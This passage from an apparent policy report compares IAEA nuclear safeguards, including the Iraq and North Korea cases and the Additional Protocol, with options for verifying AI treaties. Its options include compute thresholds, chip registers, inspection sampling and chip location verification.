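Frequent checks are meant to catch sudden removals but can miss slow ones. A fuel factory that lost 160 kilograms of 4 per cent uranium every month, a small share of what a large plant handles, would be missing a full significant quantity by the end of the year. The agency's second goal is therefore to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the whole period between two stocktakings.

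The model agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend at a plant. The unit is the person-day, meaning one inspector with access for up to eight hours. If *E* is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms, then paragraph 80 sets these yearly limits:

- for a reactor or a sealed store, 50 person-days
- for other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, 30 × √*E* person-days, or 450 if that is more
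- for any other plant, 100 + 0.4 × *E* person-days

A reprocessing plant that separates 900 kilograms of plutonium a year could receive 30 × 30, or 900, person-days of inspection, enough to keep three inspectors there full-time. A fuel factory that handles 500 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium has an *E* of 800 (500,000 × 0.04²), which allows 420 person-days.

Where *E* is five or less, these limits do not apply and the maximum is one routine inspection a year. A warehouse holding 50 tonnes of natural uranium, which is five effective kilograms and five significant quantities, would receive at most one routine inspection a year. This is tolerable only because natural uranium needs so much processing before it can be used in a weapon.

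Notice periods also depend on the material. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice at most other plants, though they may make some routine visits unannounced.

The agency increasingly tailors its schedule to each state, after working out how that state could acquire one significant quantity. According to the glossary, this gives inspectors no additional rights.

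### What lay outside the inspectors' view in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and before the 1991 Gulf War IAEA inspectors visited the three facilities it had declared at its Al Tuwaitha nuclear research centre: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. After the war a Security Council resolution gave the agency far wider rights, and inspectors found that a secret weapons programme had used other buildings on the same site.

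Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from uranium that they had secretly irradiated, converted uranium into metal and other forms, and enriched some of it with electromagnets, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). Routine inspectors had no right to enter the buildings where they did this, because none of the buildings contained a strategic point.

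Iraq had larger plants elsewhere in the country, all undeclared. Al Jesira converted uranium, Al Tarmiya was already enriching it with electromagnets, and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat was well advanced but not yet working. To supply these plants, Iraq produced more than 100 tons of ore concentrate at Al Qaim and sent it to Al Jesira. It did not use the concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal, which it had properly declared.

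A state's declaration is *correct* if everything on it is accounted for, and *complete* if nothing is missing from it. Material accountancy tests correctness much better than completeness. An inspector who added up Iraq's declared concentrate would have found that the closing stock matched the records, because nobody had diverted any of it. The Al Qaim uranium had never entered the accounts, so sending it to a secret plant left no gap in them.

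Iraq had no duty to report some of what it left out. The Al Qaim concentrate had not reached the starting point in paragraph 34(c). Workshops that machined magnets and centrifuge parts held no nuclear material. The standard rule on new plants required a description only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Al Furat could be nearly finished and still legally unreported. Iraq's secret laboratory work at Tuwaitha also used small stocks that the agency had exempted under paragraph 37. But Iraq was required to declare the plutonium it hid, so hiding it broke its agreement.

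Rosenthal and colleagues blame this failure partly on the agreement's text and partly on how the agency applied it. The opening paragraphs of the model agreement gave the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not a state had declared it. The legal definition therefore covered the plutonium at Tuwaitha, but inspectors lacked the information that might have led them to it and had no routine way to go and look.

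Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may seek a *special inspection* beyond the usual inspection points if it considers its information inadequate. But the extra access needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency can pursue the dispute through the Board and arbitration, or the Board can decide that action is "essential and urgent" and demand access without delay. Governments and officials came to see a request for a special inspection as a confrontation that called for compelling evidence. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip of that kind.

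The IAEA soon tried the procedure in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. The IAEA's samples from a declared plant pointed to several campaigns, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like stores for the resulting waste. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites, and refused again when the Board demanded access. The Security Council called on it to comply, without success, and the IAEA had no means of forcing its way into the undeclared sites.

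### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA closed some of the gaps with powers it already had. From 1992 it asked states for information about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. In 1995 the Board accepted that inspectors could take *environmental samples* wherever they already had access, for example by wiping surfaces to pick up traces of uranium or plutonium. Other measures needed new legal authority, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

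The Protocol, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), kept the definition of nuclear material and added a long list of other things for states to report. Under Article 2, a state describes every building on each of its nuclear sites and supplies a map. It gives the location and capacity of its uranium mines and reports any place with more than ten tonnes of uranium that has not yet reached the starting point. It also lists factories that make certain nuclear equipment, government-backed fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years.

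For mines and early-stage uranium, Article 2 states that the report "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy". The difference between accounting for a thing and merely reporting it affects every later step:

| | Accounted for | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nuclear material past the starting point, unless exempt | Mines, early-stage uranium, equipment factories, research without nuclear material |
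| What the state sends | Every change in stock, batch by batch | Mostly yearly declarations of places, activities and overall amounts |
| How inspectors check | Scheduled visits, with measurements | Occasional visits, on stated grounds |
| What signals a problem | Books that do not balance | A declaration that conflicts with other evidence |

If Iraq had been under such a protocol in the 1980s, it would have had to report the mill at Al Qaim and the country's total output of concentrate. The agency could then have asked where 100 tons had gone. A government that hides an enrichment plant may also hide a mill. But Iraq broke no rule by not reporting its centrifuge workshops, and under the Protocol that omission would itself be a breach. Other countries' reports can also reveal what a state has hidden. Exporters tell the IAEA every quarter about the specialised nuclear equipment they have sold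 abroad, and the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm the purchase.

Visits under the Protocol are called *complementary access*, and the grounds for them depend on the place.

- On a nuclear site, or at a mine or a store of early-stage or exempted material, inspectors may make selective visits to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there. They need no prior suspicion, and on a nuclear site they may go to any building.
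- At an equipment factory or a laboratory that works without nuclear material, they need a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it.
- Anywhere else in the country they need the same grounds, and they begin by taking environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open.

In the last two cases, a state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. Article 4 also forbids the agency to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot follow anything like the regular inspection schedule at a fuel factory.

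The agency gives written notice, with its reasons, at least 24 hours before a visit, or normally two hours before if inspectors are already working on the site and want to see a building there. If the visit concerns a question or an inconsistency, the state first gets a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state may also ask for *managed access*, which restricts inspectors in order to protect trade secrets and information useful to bomb-makers. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

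The negotiators scaled back some proposals to limit the cost and the burden on industry. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA had once proposed collecting and verifying reports on both imports and exports of equipment. The final text requires routine reports only on exports, with no systematic checks. Its equipment lists also leave out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, so a state can buy many useful machines without anyone telling the IAEA.

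Even so, the Protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. The agency draws what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for states with both agreements in force.

### Saudi Arabia's terms in 2026

Saudi Arabia is negotiating an arrangement that falls between the two agreements. Murphy (2026), in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, a Reuters report from September, describes a July deal between Washington and Riyadh that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. Critics, including the American group the Arms Control Association, objected that the deal left out the Additional Protocol. Grossi replied that an arrangement close to the Protocol on some points was in preparation.

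The November text's rule on access to "covered sites" closely resembles the Protocol's rule for buildings on a nuclear site. As reported, the text has no equivalent of the Protocol's right to follow up a question anywhere else in the country. In Iraq, such a rule would have let inspectors into the closed buildings at Tuwaitha if the whole centre had been a covered site, but not into Al Tarmiya or Al Furat.

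A secret enrichment plant outside the covered sites would break the deal, but inspectors would first have to hear of it from someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service. They would then have to ask for a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, the procedure that failed in North Korea.

Grossi's approval is easier to understand if the alternative was a comprehensive agreement alone, under which routine inspectors would see only the strategic points. A country that accepts the Protocol can later stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021 after applying it from 2016. In mid-November the deal still needed American lawmakers' approval, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026).

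## Does AI have anything that behaves like nuclear material?

The rules in INFCIRC/153 work because of the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Five of these properties matter most to inspectors, and nothing in AI has all five. Whether AI inspection could still work depends on which of them an inspection right needs.

### Five useful facts about uranium and plutonium

No state can build a nuclear bomb without fissionable material, which in practice has meant plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes getting this material as the hardest step, and designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Inspectors can therefore ignore much else, because a state whose material is all in peaceful use has no bomb, even if it employs weapons physicists and buys detonators.

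Producing nuclear material is also slow and expensive, and requires large plants. If a small workshop could make it, a correct count at a country's declared plants would give little assurance that the country had no more elsewhere. Iraq showed that a determined government can hide such plants, but its program still needed several large sites.

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, identify its isotopes from the radiation it gives off, and find traces of it on a cloth wipe, so they do not have to take the operator's word for what a cylinder contains.

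Nuclear material accountancy works only because nobody can copy the material. If some of it leaves a plant, the plant holds less than its records show. Model weights are computer files, which can be copied. If an employee takes a copy abroad, the company still has the original and its accounts still balance.

The amount and form of the material also indicate how dangerous it is, which is why the IAEA checks separated plutonium more often than reactor fuel. This relationship does not change over time. The 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that could make a bomb in 1972 could still make one today, so a limit in an old agreement keeps its meaning.

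### Three arguments that AI has no equivalent

The nuclear analogy has been popular and disputed for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) calls the comparison ubiquitous in government rhetoric and quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful AI model. Panda, who co-wrote that essay, still regards verification as one area where nuclear experience is useful.

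Three essays make the case against the analogy in different ways. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, argue from the nature of software:

1. A bomb requires specific materials in specific forms.
2. Governments can withhold those materials, and inspectors can find traces of them.
3. AI is essentially software, with no such material.
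4. Therefore safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

The third premise is true of a finished model but not of its training. Afina and Lewis grant that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes this his main reply, and compares a training run to enrichment in a centrifuge plant, which inspectors can monitor while it happens. The conclusion follows only if inspectors have to track the finished product. In the nuclear case, the IAEA tracks the ingredients of a bomb rather than the bomb itself.

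AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues from control of supply:

1. The non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which gives some countries nuclear materials and denies them to others.
2. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.
3. AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
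4. Therefore a system modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would not stop AI from spreading.

This is a good argument against relying on export bans, but inspection doesn't depend on controlling supply. Canada mines its own uranium, so no cartel could deny it the material, yet IAEA inspectors still verify its accounts. Two countries that both make chips could likewise agree to count them. The point about smuggling does apply to inspection, because inspectors who start from an incomplete inventory will check later counts against the wrong total.

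The article also points out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. A treaty on AI therefore has no natural threshold, and negotiators would have to choose one with less physics to guide them than the people who set the threshold for plutonium at 8 kilograms.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue from use:

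1. Nuclear controls depend on a hard line between peaceful and military activity, since a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing.
2. AI has no such line. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.
3. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can contain it, and users can cheaply strip out its safeguards by fine-tuning.
4. The industry is dispersed. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.
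5. Therefore controls copied from the nuclear field will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI, and governments should concentrate on norms of behaviour.

The first premise is too strong, because enrichment and reprocessing both have civil uses. The difference between civil and weapons use is in the material, and an inspector with the right instrument can tell uranium enriched to 4 per cent from uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

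No instrument gives a comparable reading for AI, which makes the second premise more troubling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, acknowledges that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime. The two runs differ at most in their code and data.

Klyman and Piliero leave room for physical controls. They accept that advanced AI needs a finite physical input, and they estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. One norm they suggest is advance notice of large training runs. Their alternative would therefore also have to specify what it covers, because this norm would require a legal definition of a large training run.

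### Can computing power take the place of uranium?

Most replies to these essays treat computing power, or "compute", as the counterpart of nuclear material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification on compute: frontier AI requires it, large installations are detectable, governments can restrict access to the hardware, the hardware's capacity is measurable, and few companies supply it. These reasons cover most of what makes nuclear material useful to inspectors, except the link between amount and danger. The board's brief shows that compute can be measured, but not how much danger a given amount poses.

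The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies.

In his June 2025 essay *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage also considers chips easier to monitor. He points out that there is only one TSMC and one ASML, which makes TSMC's most important machines, but there are nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers with countries that already have nuclear weapons, so the number of manufacturers is better evidence for the same conclusion.

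Brundage argues, more usefully, that an agency with access to the supply chain could know where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors could then check that chips were not disappearing and that nobody was carrying model weights out on a thumb drive. Each of the ten largest data centres costs billions of dollars and is hard to miss, but he expects the top 100 to be much harder to track, and the top 1,000 harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and could link several clusters for one job.

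Missing chips are also harder to find than missing uranium. They give off no radiation, so border equipment that detects nuclear material cannot detect them. Baker finds no obvious AI counterpart to the environmental samples that can reveal secret enrichment.

#### Does more compute mean more danger?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, and reports a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Compute, measured in FLOP, could serve some of the purposes that kilograms serve in nuclear inspections if that relationship stayed constant, but it changes as developers learn to get better results from less compute, and a test score does not measure danger.

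Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a treaty that capped training at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the treaty was signed. The cap would have lost most of its force even if the inspectors did their job perfectly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will erode many controls of this kind. Belfield says that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training over distant sites.

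#### What happens when the result escapes?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out another flaw in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips process data to produce model weights, so they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium more than the uranium itself.

Model weights can leave a data centre as a file, whereas enriched uranium leaves a centrifuge plant as a heavy, countable product. Information has leaked from nuclear programmes too, but the non-proliferation system has survived because a bomb design is of little use without nuclear material. Making a frontier model requires compute for expensive training, but someone who steals or downloads the weights needs only enough compute to run the model.

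### Inspection tools that need no material

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme and looks for a counterpart to each, both for model development and for compute. She does not argue over whether AI resembles uranium. The tools cover information that the state reports, that the agency collects through its own safeguards work, and that it gets from other sources. For each counterpart, she asks how technically complex it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

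Several of the 24 do not depend on measuring radioactivity or fissile material. Krawec discusses three tools in detail and gives each a different rating.

- *Open-source collection* rates high. The IAEA runs a database that automatically gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities, refreshes twice a day, and tags each item by country and stage of the fuel cycle for an analyst to check. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
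- *Voluntary reporting* rates medium. States already tell the IAEA about some trade that they have no duty to report. AI developers could similarly publish more about their compute use and safety tests, but only if they were willing.
- *Physical inventory listings* rate low. These are the itemised lists of nuclear material that feed the IAEA's accounts. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre.

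Krawec gives the low rating because no international body has the power to demand such a list, regardless of whether anyone can count chips. Her two more feasible tools are feasible partly because neither requires anyone to let inspectors in.

The mapping shows that some of the IAEA's methods could transfer to AI, but not that inspectors could work without a defined object to inspect. A news report about an unexplained building is useful to the IAEA mainly because the agency can compare it with a country's declaration and, under an Additional Protocol, ask to visit. An AI database would also reveal many unexplained buildings, but inspectors would still need a legal basis to visit them.

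### Which objections apply to any object?

Nuclear agreements have covered machines and events as well as substances, although several of the objections assume that a safeguarded object must be a substance. Baker describes American and Russian treaties that limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors counted one by one. Test bans cover nuclear explosions, which about 300 monitoring stations around the world can detect from their sound waves or airborne particles. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the IAEA monitor the places where Iran built and stored centrifuges. The machine or event did not have to behave like uranium, but each agreement had to define it well enough for someone to check it.

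The intangibility of software is therefore an objection to inspecting weights, but not to inspecting chips or buildings. Chips emit no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, but inspectors can still count declared ones. The failure of export controls would matter most for a treaty meant to keep AI from certain countries.

Other objections apply whatever the negotiators choose to inspect. If beneficial and criminal training look the same from outside, inspectors cannot enforce a rule about purpose by looking at hardware. The rule must cover something visible, such as size, or inspectors need access to code and data. If the link between compute and danger keeps changing, any threshold will need regular revision, and the IAEA's experience with paragraph 34(c) suggests that this is awkward when every state must consent. Inspecting a developer also cannot bring back a model it has already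 published.

Speed is also a problem for every candidate. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to detect a violation and respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months, and that nobody yet knows.

The last of these general difficulties is secrecy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. In missile inspections, soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. Training code can't be hidden in this way if an AI inspector has to read it to learn what a model is for.

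### Six tests for a workable object

The five facts about nuclear material and the problem of secrecy give six tests for chips, clusters, training runs and weights. The tests are matters of degree, and even nuclear material does not pass all of them perfectly, as Iraq's hidden plants showed.

1. Can anyone do what the treaty forbids without the object?
2. How hard is the object to make or obtain, and could a state do so in secret?
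3. Can inspectors count or measure it themselves, without relying on the operator's word?
4. If someone removes or copies it, do the accounts show a discrepancy?
5. Do its amount and form show how close a party is to a violation, does that relationship last, and would inspectors see the change in time to act?
6. Can inspectors check it without learning secrets that the host will refuse to share?

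## Could the object be the advanced chip?

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a chip removed from a data centre leaves an empty slot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training job over many sites. Negotiators who chose the chip as the safeguarded object would have to decide which chips to cover and when inspection of a chip begins and ends.

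### The American export-control definition

The most precise legal definition of an AI chip comes from US export controls. Entry 3A090 on the American list of controlled goods covers advanced chips, which exporters may not send to China and some other countries without a licence. The entry relies on a measure called *total processing performance* (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure in a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The formula is:

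TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits in each number multiplied

The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's TPP by quoting a different number format. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. The formula also excludes the apparent speedup from sparsity, in which a chip skips some of the zeros in its data.

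The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, simplified entry 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their silicon area.

Two newer thresholds use the same measure. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. They presume refusal for chips that reach either limit. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, remote access to a large amount of computing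 power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts that threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

A numerical definition also still applies when the terminology changes. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, follows an executive order in replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but this change does not affect which chips need a licence.

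Inspectors can check a chip's TPP themselves. The January rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample, which the laboratory chooses, from every shipment to China. It measures processing performance, memory speed and the speed of the chip's links to other chips, much as the IAEA tests samples of uranium. But China would hardly accept an American laboratory's results under a treaty that bound both countries.

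### A draft treaty without a bright line

The MIRI draft defines *advanced computer chips* as those made with the 28-nanometre process or anything more advanced. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, so the class includes most phone and laptop processors. *AI chips* are a subset "designed primarily for AI computations", and the draft also counts hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI.

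The wide class matters mainly for trade with outsiders. Members may sell each other ordinary advanced chips freely, but they need authorisation to sell them to a country that has not joined. Tracking applies to the narrower class, which is harder to define because it depends on what the designer intended the chip for. The draft's examples include neural processing units, which many phones now contain, so a literal reading could extend tracking to those phones' chips.

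Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp boundary separates AI chips from other chips, and they leave a more precise definition to an annex. They use the total capacity of a group of chips to decide what inspectors must monitor. They add that today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, because they have far more fast memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. These differences help an inspector in 2026, but chip designs will change.

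The American definition is better suited to inspection because different laboratories should get the same TPP when they test the same chip. Lawyers may disagree about its designer's main purpose.

### Where could safeguards on a chip begin?

Uranium passes through several chemical forms before it reaches the starting point of safeguards, and a chip is also made in stages. Inspectors could count something different at each stage.

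| Stage | What inspectors would count | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Silicon discs, and the processors printed on each | Little, though many of the processors will prove faulty |
| Memory production | Stacks of fast memory | Chips that use another kind of memory |
| Testing and packaging | Finished chips with serial numbers | Good processors that the plant wrote off as faulty |
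| Sale | Invoices and shipments | Chips that the maker kept or sold secretly |
| Installation | Chips in racks | Everything that disappeared on the way |

Suppose a plant prints 60 chips on each of 1,000 discs, 60,000 in all. Testing rejects 12,000, and packaging ruins 960 of the rest, so 47,040 finished chips leave for customers. Inspectors who start at the packaging plant's exit can confirm the 47,040 but cannot tell whether all 12,000 rejects failed. If they start at fabrication, they can ask to see the rejects.

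Inspectors could check the declared chip output against memory purchases. If each chip needs six memory stacks, the declared output would use 282,240, and a packaging plant that bought 300,000 would have to explain the other 17,760.

Article VI of the MIRI draft requires monitoring from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared facility. Where monitoring is not feasible, production must stop. Scher and colleagues think monitoring can feasibly start this early because TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and because two or three companies dominate fast memory. They mention China's emerging supply chain as a complication, and inspectors would need the same access there.

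The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles offers an imperfect precedent. Its inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to hold a missile. But a lorry full of AI chips looks much like a lorry full of phone chips, so inspectors at a chip plant would need to go inside, or at least see test results and production records.

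American law already places duties on companies at the fabrication stage. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses the risk that a factory may not know what a customer's processor is for. According to Morrison Foerster, fabricators and packagers must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips for data centres, unless the designer has official approval or someone can rebut the presumption. The November 2026 rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to rebut it. A treaty could use the same presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so that inspectors would not have to argue over a chip's purpose.

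Counting chips at the factory is still not enough. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. An inspector at TSMC could have counted those chips correctly and still recorded the wrong owner.

### Custody from the factory to the scrapyard

Article V of the draft covers chips already in use. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member must send the treaty's technical body a register of its AI chips, except those in groups below a small size limit. The register gives the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members must update it at least every 90 days.

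Members must also give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. The IAEA receives similar notice of large uranium exports, but it has no power to delay them.

A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Nuclear safeguards can end when material is consumed, diluted or practicably irrecoverable, but computing does not use up a chip. Without this rule, an operator could report good chips as broken and move them elsewhere. The rule would also create a lot of work for inspectors. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 failed each year, inspectors would have about 14 dead chips a day to log and eventually see destroyed. The draft has no simplified procedure for such routine losses, though its annexes, which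 have not been written yet, could supply one.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to keep custody of a sensitive production run. Employees watched it at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive and open to abuse, and it would be very hard to use for millions of chips. A treaty would need to rely on registers and seals for most shipments and use human escorts for only a few.

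### What could inspectors check on a visit?

Under a mandate based on chips, inspectors could read serial numbers, compare stock lists with shipping records, open crates and look into racks. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. Suppose a register lists 8,000 chips and the operator has secretly removed 160 of them, or 2 per cent. If an inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

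The check works only if the operator cannot borrow chips from another site or swap their labels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes security cameras to ensure declared chips stay in place and notes that inspectors could begin this kind of work at once if governments let them in.

Stock checks reveal fewer secrets than reading a company's code, but a list of chips still shows the location and size of a country's data centres. Military and intelligence agencies may object even to that. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

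But, as in the earlier example of the oversized training job, none of these checks would show inspectors what the chips were computing. Remote tracking would not show this either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, stresses that the software would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about its models, data or computations. That limit is meant to reassure chip owners, but it is a serious gap for a treaty on training.

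Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or working in a training cluster controlled by a middleman with Chinese ties. American regulators have met the same difficulty, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without any chip entering China. Their November 2026 rule on remote access therefore added a test of who uses the chip. An AI treaty would likewise need a separate right to check workloads, and the MIRI draft has one in another article.

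### How many chips are missing?

There is no official worldwide register of AI chips, so the number made and the number in use are both estimates. Governments have better evidence about diverted chips, though it is far from complete.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give researchers a minimum for the total. Researchers then use statistical models to estimate the undetected smuggling, which could be half or 90 per cent of the total.

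Chips change hands often, which helps smugglers. A chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and most of these sales take place outside the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

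American authorities have tried hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an inquiry into suspected chip diversion in Singapore.

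Smuggling chips breaks American export law, but a treaty would have different aims. If China joined one, its government could declare the smuggled chips like any others. But the companies holding them would have good reason not to report them unless the treaty protected them from American penalties. An amnesty for chips declared in the first 120 days might make the register more complete than a year of searching would.

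### Can a chip report its own location?

The leading proposal for tracking chips remotely times a signal's round trip. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

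Feldgoise and two colleagues compared timed signals with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other forms of geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals passed. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise would still keep inspectors for follow-up work and says the signals have serious limitations.

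Those results concern smugglers, and a government cheating on a treaty would have far greater resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's secret key as the main weakness. A state laboratory that extracted the key could put it into another device near the server, and that device would answer for the chip while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so their draft depends on inspectors with physical access.

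Location verification is nearly ready for use against ordinary smugglers. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank) concludes that a software-only version is feasible and fairly cheap, and would work better alongside a central chip registry. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on H100s.

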